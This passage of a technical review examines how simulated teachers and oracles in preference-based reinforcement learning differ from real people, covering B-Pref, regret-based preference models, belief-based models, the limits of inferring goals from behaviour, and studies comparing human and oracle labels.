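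B-Pref gave other researchers a common test for new algorithms. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, trained the reward model to predict both what happens next and what the teacher prefers. With 50 oracle comparisons on Walker, this raised PEBBLE's normalised return, averaged over training, from 0.21 to between 0.62 and 0.66, depending on the version. The benefit was especially large when labels were few or some were incorrect.

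Later work sometimes uses the teachers' names for different behaviour. The original Skip teacher discards pairs in which both clips are poor, but the one Metcalf and colleagues describe discards a random 10% of pairs, so its skips no longer represent a person's judgement about the clips.

### What B-Pref counts as a mistake

All six teachers base their answers on the benchmark reward, so the task's designers have already decided what good behaviour is. The answers can be noisy, missing or weighted towards the end of a clip, but an error still means a departure from that reward. The final score uses the same reward or the designers' rule for success. None of the six teachers would have taught the cleaning robot in the earlier example to avoid damaging the varnish.

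The Myopic teacher shows how this definition can misclassify a person. In the walking example, it prefers the clip of a robot setting off to the clip of one stopping, which B-Pref treats as short-sightedness. But a person might make the same choice because a robot that has started to walk is in a better position, and there is evidence that people judge clips by more than the reward collected in them. Although SimTeacher can reproduce this choice, the benchmark can only count it as a mistake.

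The same assumption appears in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). It lists three differences between its oracle and realistic human labelling: the form of the feedback, how much of the data is labelled, and noise. The researchers tested only noise, which they call an established way to make oracle experiments more realistic. Their methods performed well despite the noise, which gave them "some confidence" that the methods would work with people. That confidence is reasonable if people differ from the oracle mainly by making random errors, but the list omits the possibility that a person wants something different from the task.

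Lee and colleagues also tested one fault at a time. This isolates the effect of each fault, but real teachers can be forgetful, careless and unsure at once, and the faults interact. In the walking example, a teacher with the Stoc, Mistake and Myopic settings together would pick segment A about 36% of the time, compared with 73% for Stoc alone. Lee and colleagues note that SimTeacher can combine faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every question and finds that the resulting reward models differ substantially from those trained on oracle labels.

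The tasks were also limited to four with dense rewards, which arrive at nearly every step, and the agents received measurements such as joint positions instead of camera images. Lee and colleagues chose these conditions so that problems with exploration and vision wouldn't affect the results. Dense rewards also avoid the difficulty that simulated teachers have with rare rewards. Metcalf and colleagues mention a related problem with tasks that subtract the same penalty at every step. All segments of equal length then have equal totals, so a simulated teacher can't tell them apart.

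### Errors that depend on what the clip shows

B-Pref's Mistake teacher is equally likely to be wrong about any pair of clips. People probably make more errors on some pairs than on others, for instance when two clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a function $N(A, B)$, the probability that the teacher reverses the oracle's answer for clips $A$ and $B$. If $N$ is 0.1 for every pair, the teacher is the same as Mistake. In feature-dependent noise, $N$ varies with the content of the clips.

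One version concentrated errors on clips with similar movements, another tied them to differences in the torque at the robot's joints, and a third placed them on pairs for which the reward model predicted nearly equal total rewards. Hybrid versions combined two of these patterns. The learner was RIME, an algorithm that filters or corrects labels that contradict its reward model's predictions. RIME was designed for errors spread evenly over all pairs.

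With 10% of labels wrong, the average final returns over five runs included these:

| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all pairs | 848 | 652 | 575 |
| On clips with similar movements | 777 | 585 | 443 |
| On pairs the reward model finds close | 918 | 550 | 460 |
| On pairs that are both similar and close | 762 | 562 | 326 |

Across all versions and tasks, feature-dependent noise at this level gave a lower average return than even noise in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the four exceptions were all on Walker. Individual gaps are uncertain because returns varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for even noise on Quadruped was 270). The pattern is clearer in some results with 40% of labels wrong. On Cheetah, the average return was 309 with even noise and almost 0 when the errors fell on pairs that were both similar and close.

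Errors can also be less harmful than their number suggests, so a teacher's error rate alone is a poor guide to how much an agent can learn from it. Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, as teachers for a pole-balancing task. The smallest model disagreed with the benchmark reward on 46% of comparisons, which is close to guessing. The agent still reached a return of −201, where values nearer zero are better, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, and confusing those does little damage.

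This work changes the noise but not the success criterion. Every error is still a reversal of the answer that the benchmark reward gives, and the score is still the benchmark return. Li and colleagues link some errors to torque, arguing that violent joint movements make a robot look unstable and confuse the teacher. But a person who consistently preferred gentler movements would also disagree with the benchmark most often when torques differed, and that preference would count as confusion in this model. Li and colleagues leave user studies of how often people make such errors to future work.

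### Simulating other kinds of feedback

People can also rate a clip, demonstrate a task or correct a robot's attempt. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes a program that simulates six kinds of feedback, using the benchmark reward and agents already trained on that reward.

- **Ratings.** The program sorts segments into ten equal ranges of return and scores them from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons.** It prefers the segment with the higher return and leaves out pairs that are very close.
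- **Demonstrations.** It records the best of several expert agents performing the task.
- **Corrections.** It lets an expert start from the same situation as the original segment, and keeps the new attempt if it earns more.
- **Descriptions.** It groups similar situations and actions, then reports the average reward of each group.
- **Descriptive preferences.** It compares the average rewards of two such groups.

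The researchers trained agents on ten simulated tasks, including walking, driving and moving an object with a robot arm. Comparisons, the usual type of feedback, were often no better than the alternatives. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, and descriptions were less affected than most other types when the researchers added noise.

But this ranking assumes a teacher who can give every kind of feedback about equally well. The program calculates the average reward of a group of situations as easily as it compares two clips, and the researchers set similar noise levels for all six types. A person might find one format easy and another nearly impossible, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice. The 2017 test of scores against comparisons had the same weakness.

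The success criterion is also unchanged, and episode return or a written success rule still determines which agent did best. The simulation adds new ways to express the benchmark reward, and its noise comes from random numbers added to rewards or to the experts' behaviour. The researchers call for experiments with people to set realistic noise levels for each type of feedback.

### Simulated users who want different things

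Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, change the success criterion. A company that sells walking aids or powered exoskeletons may have customers with different preferences but can't afford to validate a separate policy for each customer, so their method sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy per group.

To test it, they created 30 simulated users who label single clips as good or bad. Each user has its own weights for three qualities. For two of the four simulated robots, these are steady posture, consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. A clip has a score between 0 and 1 on each quality, and the user calls it good if the weighted average exceeds 0.5.

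Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for posture, 0.5 for direction and 0.2 for speed. A user who weights these 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives the clip 0.79 and calls it good, while a user who weights them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gives it 0.30 and calls it bad. Neither user is making a mistake, but one of them would be counted as wrong under any single benchmark reward.

Kim and colleagues then add errors adapted from B-Pref. They choose one of the five faults at random for each label, which alters 16% of the labels at one noise level and 28% at the other. Some faults change meaning because there is only one clip to judge. Here, "equal" means the clip is close to the borderline between good and bad, and "skip" means a label goes missing at random.

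The researchers scored the trained policies by how well each user's assigned policy satisfied that user's own weights. They reported the average over all users, the average for the worst-off 30%, and a geometric mean, which penalises inequality. Each user had labelled only 50 or 100 clips. Without noise, three or five shared policies did better on all three measures than a single policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. The advantage largely remained after the researchers added noise.

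Satisfying one designer's idea of good walking is no longer enough for an agent to succeed, and the results show when a minority of users is dissatisfied. But the researchers wrote every user's formula and chose the three qualities those users could care about. A real customer might find the finished exoskeleton too noisy, which no simulated user could complain about. Kim and colleagues plan to extend the work to real human preferences and physical robots.

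## What a person's preference refers to: the delivery-task experiments

B-Pref's simulated teachers judge a clip by the reward that the robot collects during it, but people may look further ahead. Suppose a car in one clip speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a car in another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape reduces the reward in the second and the crash happens after the first clip ends. Most people would probably still prefer the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to question whether people judge clips by the reward within them, as most preference-learning algorithms assume. They taught people a small driving game, asked them to compare clips from it, and checked which of two formulas predicted the answers better.

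### Summed reward and regret

The usual summed-reward model puts each clip's total reward, also called its partial return, into the Bradley–Terry formula. The alternative uses regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would earn from situation $s$ onwards. If nothing in the task depends on chance, a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ has

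$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum r + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

The bracket contains the reward collected in the clip plus the most that the agent could still earn afterwards. A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0, and every mistake raises it. The regret model then predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(A) - \text{regret}(B)}}$$

Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 50, so the best return from $n$ steps away is $50 - n$. Two three-step clips show a van that starts four steps from the goal. In clip A it drives towards the goal, and in clip B it drives away.

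| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal at the end | 1 step | 7 steps |
| Summed reward | −3 | −3 |
| Best return from the start | 46 | 46 |
| Best return from the end | 49 | 43 |
| Regret | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 | 46 − (−3 + 43) = 6 |

The summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people choose clip A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-6})$, or about 99.8%. Almost anyone who knows where the goal is would choose A, but an oracle that adds up rewards scores both clips equally.

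The two models also treat luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the summed reward is high. But the general version of regret compares each action's expected return with that of the best action available, so buying the ticket still counts as a mistake.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers from a regret-following teacher are enough to find the best policies, even if the teacher never makes a random error. They also proved that unlimited answers may not be enough when the teacher follows summed reward. The example shows one reason. If the designers add 2 to the reward for every step, the penalty of 1 becomes a bonus of 1. Both clips' totals rise by 6, so the summed-reward model predicts the same answers. But the best policy changes, because the van now gets more reward by driving around forever than by arriving. This problem disappears if every episode has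 the same length, which may partly explain why researchers often fix the length.

### The delivery task

The experiment used a van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, and either event ended the episode. Each step gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick road. Some squares also held a coin, which added 1, or a roadblock, which subtracted 1. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out. The difficulty of finding the best route made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

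The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and first had them learn the rules by driving the van themselves. The instructions expressed rewards in dollars, and the goal was to maximise profit. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or answer "can't tell", which the researchers left out of the analysis.

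The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 people for scoring too low on a test of whether they understood the game, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

Like the 2017 contractors, these participants had learned a written reward before they judged any clips, so the study can show how people turn a known goal into comparisons, but not what they want from a delivery van. Because the reward was known, the researchers could compute the summed reward and the regret of every clip and see which one predicted the participants' answers.

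They measured fit by the average penalty $-\log P$ on answers held back from fitting. The last column below converts each penalty into the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual answer.

| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits people's answers better but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but the gap might differ in size for clips chosen at random.

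Another test doesn't depend on the exact regret formula. The researchers looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward and found that the start and end positions still affected people's choices, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups that had enough data. So people's choices contain information about what happens before and after the clip, which the summed-reward model ignores.

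The researchers then trained reward models on the human answers and scored the resulting policies by the game's own reward. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random driving.

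With enough of the right data, a model that describes people less accurately can still get a near-perfect score. A researcher who saw only the final scores from the large datasets would have no reason to suspect that the summed-reward model was wrong about people.

### When the teacher and the learner share a model

Simulated teachers make this kind of error even harder to find. In most benchmarks, both the teacher and the learning algorithm use summed reward. If real people use regret, the benchmark can't reveal it, because the teacher's answers all follow the learner's assumption, apart from any noise the researchers add. An algorithm designed for regret might even do worse than its rivals on such a benchmark but better with people.

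Knox and colleagues compared the preference models on 100 randomly generated delivery maps, with each model learning from answers it had generated itself. The regret model did better at every dataset size. This is evidence that regret-based answers would be more informative if people gave them. Only the human data can show whether people do, because in this test the simulated teacher answered the way the learner assumed it would.

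In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tested how much a wrong assumption matters by pairing a simulated teacher whose preferences follow regret with a learner that assumes they follow summed reward. The learner learns roughly the negative of each step's regret, called the optimal advantage, instead of the reward. In the van example, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, whereas the real reward is −1 for both.

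The mistake is often harmless. In every situation the best action has a value of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still choose the best actions. It can even learn faster than from the real reward, because it finds out immediately whether each step was good. This may partly explain why the 2017 contractors, who gave credit for progress towards overtaking, taught Enduro better than the oracle did.

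Small errors in the learned values can cause bad behaviour. Suppose every value is too high by 1.5, an error that comparisons of equal-length clips can't detect. A step towards the goal is then worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5. The van gains a total reward of 1 each time it drives one step forwards and one step back, so it does this forever and never delivers anything. If the values are too low instead, an agent may end the episode as soon as it can.

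Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that used them correctly, by taking the action with the highest value. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict the better agent by checking whether driving in a loop earned a positive total. They suggest that this tolerance for error explains why the summed-reward model has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly. But they warn against relying on it, because the learned reward often still contains an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or prolonging it.

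The success of chatbots doesn't show which model is right either. Their developers usually collect comparisons of single replies and train the chatbot to maximise the learned reward of each reply on its own. Knox and colleagues show that the two models lead to the same algorithm under these conditions.

### What people believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that people compare a clip with perfect behaviour, but they may have a less capable agent in mind. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but the inland road is better to teach a car that will learn only a rough imitation of what it sees. Their belief-based model therefore replaces the best possible policy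 in the regret formula with the policy the person expects the agent to have after training.

They tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. Each participant compared 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car saved time in a way that would be dangerous if done imperfectly, while the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched no such video.

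People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers recruited 259 people, but the final analysis covers only 46 per group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Ordinary preference datasets also include hesitant answers, which beliefs might affect more or less strongly.

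A simulation tested what happens when the teacher's beliefs about the agent are wrong. The agent had to cross a small grid with two cliff squares, and the researchers varied how often it moved at random and how often the simulated teacher assumed it would. When the agent moved at random half the time, it earned −7.36 on average if the teacher knew this and −8.45 if the teacher assumed it never did. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At 10% noise, the agent earned more when the teacher assumed no random moves (3.11 against 1.47). The simulated teachers were programmed to follow the belief-based model, so the results can't show that people form preferences this way.

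If people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the agent's skill, the question "which clip do you prefer?" is ambiguous. One person may choose the better driving, while another may choose the driving this car should try to learn. Their answers can be opposite and both reasonable. This ambiguity doesn't arise with an ordinary oracle, because it would give the same answer for a skilled agent and a clumsy one.

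### Training people to fit the model

Researchers usually respond to a mismatch between people and a preference model by improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the people's answers instead. They used the delivery game again and steered participants towards either summed reward or regret in three ways:

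- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's summed reward or regret.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing clips by it.
- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table compares each group with a control group. A learned reward is better here if it produced near-optimal driving more often, which the researchers judged from graphs.

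| Method | People per group | Target model | Did answers fit it better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | No |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
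| | | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers isn't possible in practice, because calculating them requires the reward that the system is supposed to learn. People can be trained, but the lessons on regret didn't carry over to a new game with a spaceship. The researchers suspect that the calculations had tired people out. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people judge by expected outcomes instead shifted their answers significantly towards the regret model.

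Training people to use summed reward made their answers fit the model much better but made the learned reward worse, so a close fit between people and the model isn't enough for success. The researchers blame the weakness identified in the 2022 proofs, that different rewards can produce the same summed-reward answers. They nevertheless conclude that all the training methods improved the learned rewards, which contradicts their results.

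Whether this approach solves the problem or redefines success depends on what the training changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that it changes only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This fairly describes the delivery game, where everyone had learned the same reward beforehand and the score used that reward. The training helped participants communicate what they had learned in a form that the algorithm could use.

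Outside the laboratory, nobody gives people a list of rewards. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot prefers a slower route because it doesn't frighten the cat. To teach the owner to add up rewards, a trainer has to explain what counts as a reward. If the explanation covers dirt, time and electricity, the owner may learn to leave the cat out. The owner's answers would then fit the model better, but the robot would be worse by the owner's own standards. Training people on an unrelated example reduces this risk, but the spaceship experiment didn't test this because the researchers also taught participants the new game's reward.

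Rewording is safer in this respect if the question leaves people free to decide what matters. An owner asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" can still count the cat. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is meant to exclude later consequences, so it is a good question only if the algorithm also treats the answers as judgments of the clip alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored the finished agents by the game's reward. To find out whether any of these methods had changed people's goals, researchers would instead have to ask well-informed people who had never had the training which agents they approved of.

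### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

All of these models assume how people's goals lead to their choices. Learning this relationship from data would be better, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that it can't be learned from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

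Take a driver who always follows the shortest route to the destination. Each of these pairs explains the driver's behaviour perfectly:

- The driver wants to arrive and plans well.
- The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces this route whatever the goal is.
- The driver gets a reward for each action that is in fact part of this route, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
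- The driver gets a penalty for each of those actions, and the planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.
- The driver wants to stay away from the destination and gets every decision backwards.

Watching the driver for longer doesn't help, since the pairs predict the same actions in every situation. For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. An AI system that chose one of these rewards without further assumptions could incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

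The same ambiguity exists in the Bradley–Terry formula. If both the reward and the rationality constant β change sign, every predicted choice stays the same. Preference-learning algorithms avoid this by assuming that β is positive, meaning people choose the better clip more often than the worse one. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the comparisons.

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists do with other problems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and their argument has three steps.

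1. Any explanation of the behaviour can generate the behaviour itself. A few more lines of code turn that into the second, third or fourth pair in the list, so these strange pairs are almost as short as the shortest explanation.
2. Reversing both the goal and the planner only adds two minus signs, so a person's real goals and their exact opposites are about equally simple.
3. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the strange ones, because it also has to specify which actions are errors and how serious they are.

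They prove the first two steps, given a programming language that can express these operations briefly. The third is a conjecture. To support it, they point out that describing human biases takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple method for separating goals from errors.

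The third step is the easiest to dispute. Any full description of human behaviour is long, including one based on goals and biases. If goals and imperfect planning produce the behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to account for it. The strange pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to include that description and add something to it. Similar reasoning may also count against simplicity in physics, where few people would accept the conclusion. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into the "initial conditions" and leave the laws of nature empty, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

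This objection doesn't deal very well with the reversed pair. Even if the real goals have the shorter description, it is shorter by only two minus signs, which is a tiny margin for choosing between what someone wants and the opposite. The consequences also differ from those in physics, where a strange division between laws and initial conditions still predicts everything that happens. An AI system that settles on the wrong reward will try to bring about the wrong things.

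Another option is to accept the result and add assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. They call these "normative assumptions" because they define what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One early method mentioned in the paper starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors. Dandekar and colleagues list several other methods that try to separate a person's goals from false beliefs about the world. Asking people what they want can also help, but their answers are behaviour too, and someone still has to assume that the answers are sincere and well informed.

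The summed-reward and regret models are both assumptions of this kind. Researchers could check them in the delivery game because they had taught everyone the reward, although the driving study had no such reward. After watching the crash, participants wrote less favourable comments about the car's abilities, which supports the explanation that their beliefs had changed. But a crash could also make people care more about safety, which would lead them to choose the same cautious clips.

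## Studies that put people in the simulated teacher's place

In the delivery game, people's choices followed a different rule from the one most simulated teachers use. Researchers can test how much such differences matter by training the same algorithm on the same task, once with a simulated teacher and once with people, and comparing the two agents, but few of these comparisons are large.

A simulated teacher can mislead researchers by inflating scores or by changing how algorithms rank. Suppose algorithm A scores 90 and algorithm B scores 80 with a simulated teacher. If they score 70 and 60 when people teach them, the simulated teacher inflated both scores, but A is still better. If they score 60 and 70, B is better, and anyone who relied on the simulated scores chose the wrong algorithm. Inflated scores matter most to someone deciding whether a method is good enough to use, while changed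 rankings matter most to researchers, who use benchmarks mainly to choose between methods.

### An oracle and a crowd teach the same robot

The most thorough comparison is by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They taught the simulated robot Walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained some agents on the benchmark reward, some on a reward learned from an oracle, and some on a reward learned from people. The reward models used the group's earlier technique of predicting what happens next.

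Every agent began with 10,000 steps without feedback, then received ten rounds of feedback, 20,000 steps apart. In each round of human feedback, the researchers took 200 pairs of clips and asked 50 people about each pair. People could choose either clip, call the two equal, or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs whose majority answer was "cannot tell" and used 100 of the rest to update the reward model. After the last round, at step 190,000, the agents trained for another 310,000 steps without feedback. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

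With fifty votes per pair, this crowd is a much more consistent teacher than one person. If each person independently picked the better clip 70% of the time, the majority would pick it more than 99% of the time. Careless mistakes like those B-Pref simulates therefore can't explain much of the difference between this crowd and the oracle. Where the two disagreed, most people probably saw something in the clips that the reward function leaves out, or missed something that it includes.

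The scores below are normalised returns averaged over a stretch of training.

| Stretch of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of feedback (separate test) | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full experiment, up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full experiment, after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
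| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the separate test, agents trained for 20,000 steps on a reward learned from the first round alone. This is the study's cleanest comparison of people with the oracle, because both judged exactly the same clips. In later rounds each agent produced its own clips, so the two teachers judged different behaviour. The score of 1.01 for running means that the agent did about as well as one with direct access to the benchmark reward, but after so little training, probably neither could run.

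People did better than the oracle after one round and about as well while feedback continued. They did clearly worse once feedback stopped, especially on standing, the easiest task.

### Ties and agreement

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early advantage to ties. In the first round, the crowd sometimes called two clips equal, but the oracle never did, because it compared the clips' summed rewards, which are almost never exactly the same. Early clips show mostly random movement, so most differences between them don't matter. The B-Pref results had already suggested that an oracle can teach better if it calls two clips a tie when their summed rewards are close.

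The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test an oracle that could report ties. If such an oracle had matched the crowd, that would have shown the early advantage came from the extra answer option rather than human insight about walking.

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The oracle gave no ties, so every human tie counts as a mismatch, and people reversed the oracle's choice in only some of the mismatches. Running had the lowest match rate but also the smallest difference in return, so a simulated teacher can produce a similar score without giving the same answers as people.

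People agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Yet the agents that people had taught fell behind just after that last round.

Metcalf and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the difficulty of comparisons changes as the robot gets closer to the target behaviour. They write in one place that comparisons become harder for people, but suggest in another that comparisons become easier because a pair more often contains one clip that is clearly better.

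The rise in kappa supports the second account, but easy questions don't necessarily produce useful answers. When one robot is standing and the other is on the floor, nearly everyone picks the first, and the answer does little to improve the reward model. Improving a robot that already stands requires judgements about small differences in posture. People may not notice or care about these differences, whereas an oracle detects them however small they are.

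A further test fits this explanation. The researchers trained reward models on three selections of 100 pairs from the first round: those with the most agreement, those with the least, and a random sample. For walking, the normalised returns were 0.56 with the most agreement, 0.49 with the least and 0.87 with the random sample. For standing, they were 0.55, 0.44 and 0.66. For running, the pairs with the most agreement did about as well as the random sample. For the other two tasks, keeping only the pairs on which people agreed removed something the reward model needed, although it looks like a sensible way to clean up human data.

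The timing of the gap suggests another possible cause. The reward models stopped changing at step 190,000, and the 2018 Atari experiments had shown that agents can find loopholes in a reward model that has stopped learning. Metcalf and colleagues suspect that the rewards learned from people generalised less well to new behaviour. People's late labels may have been less informative, or the rewards learned from people may have needed correcting for longer. More rounds of feedback would have helped separate these explanations.

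### Did the oracle inflate the results?

The normalised return after the last round, averaged over the three tasks, was 0.65 with people and 0.82 with the oracle. Testing with only the oracle would therefore have overestimated the final return with people by about a quarter. Metcalf and colleagues call this gap "especially concerning" because they think it means that rewards learned from people capture the target behaviour less well.

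That reading assumes that the benchmark reward, which also produced the oracle's labels, defines the target behaviour. A robot that stands with bent knees, for example, might satisfy everyone watching and still lose points for not standing at full height.

An agent can score well on the walking task by running, because the benchmark's walking reward sets a minimum speed but no maximum. One frame in the paper shows a "walking" robot that people had taught with both feet off the ground, which means it is running. Agents taught to walk by people still had a normalised return of 0.80. Metcalf and colleagues reused the 2017 instructions for Walker, whose goal in 2017 was to move to the right, so people who preferred the faster robot may have been following the instructions.

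The researchers could have asked the crowd to judge the finished robots. For example, 50 people could have compared each of 20 pairs of clips per task, with one clip showing a robot taught by people and the other a robot taught by the oracle. That would have required 3,000 more answers, about 1% of the number they had already collected. If people had preferred the oracle's robots, the case for inflation would be strong. If they had preferred the robots that people had taught, human teaching would have succeeded in a way that the benchmark score didn't reflect. The study shows that an oracle inflates the benchmark score, but not whether it produces robots that people like better.

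Metcalf and colleagues endorse simulated teachers but also warn against relying on them. They write in the abstract that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate" preference-learning methods. In the conclusion, they caution that findings about an algorithm's performance with simulated teachers may not carry over to people, although the findings probably do carry over until the final round of feedback. Muslimani and Taylor cite the study as a reason to test with real people.

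The warning has better support than the endorsement. Developing a method means comparing versions of it, and Metcalf and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm. Their experiment can show that scores differ between teachers, but not whether people and an oracle would rank two algorithms in the same order.

### Demonstrations from people and from trained agents

The evidence about rankings is better in imitation learning, where a system learns from demonstrations. Researchers usually record these demonstrations from an agent that has already trained on the benchmark reward, rather than from a person.

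Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in adversarial imitation learning. In these methods, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The researchers varied more than 50 settings at random and scored the resulting agents by the benchmark reward.

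Their tasks used five simulated robots that had to move forwards and a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer in a nail. Trained agents supplied demonstrations for all eight tasks. The door and hammer tasks also had human demonstrations, so the researchers could compare the two sources directly. The best option depended on the source for three of the design choices:

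| Design choice | Best with demonstrations from trained agents | Best with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
| What the discriminator sees | Situations and actions, on most tasks | Situations only |
| Safeguard against overfitting | Spectral normalisation, among others | PUGAIL |

In both formulas, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. When $D$ is 0.99, both give a reward of about 4.6. When $D$ is 0.01, the first gives −4.6 and the second gives 0.01. An agent that does something the demonstrator would never do therefore gets a large penalty under the first formula and almost no reward under the second.

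Orsini and colleagues suspect that the heavy punishment causes trouble with human data because an agent can't always match what a person did. The demonstrators decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the agents' episodes always lasted exactly 200. An agent might have to make the same movement at a different speed, so its actions would differ from the person's even if it opened the door in the same way. This would also explain why hiding the actions from the discriminator helped.

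People also pause to think, so they may stay still at one moment and move decisively at the next in the same situation, whereas a trained agent usually behaves more consistently. A discriminator can overfit to these habits instead of learning what the task requires. Human demonstrations therefore worked better with smaller discriminators, slower learning and stronger safeguards. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, and PUGAIL changes the penalty that the discriminator learns from.

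A laboratory that tuned its method only on demonstrations from trained agents would have made the wrong choice for these human datasets in all three rows of the table. The ranking changes, which is a more serious problem for a benchmark than a uniform drop in scores.

Only two tasks had human data, however, which Orsini and colleagues admit is too little for general conclusions. Some of the difference may also come from the varying lengths of these particular demonstrations, which have little to do with human behaviour in general. The scoring can also penalise an agent for copying people faithfully, because the door task gives the most reward for a fully open door, while a person might stop slightly earlier because the door is open enough. The researchers knew about this mismatch but still judged the benchmark reward a reasonable measure.

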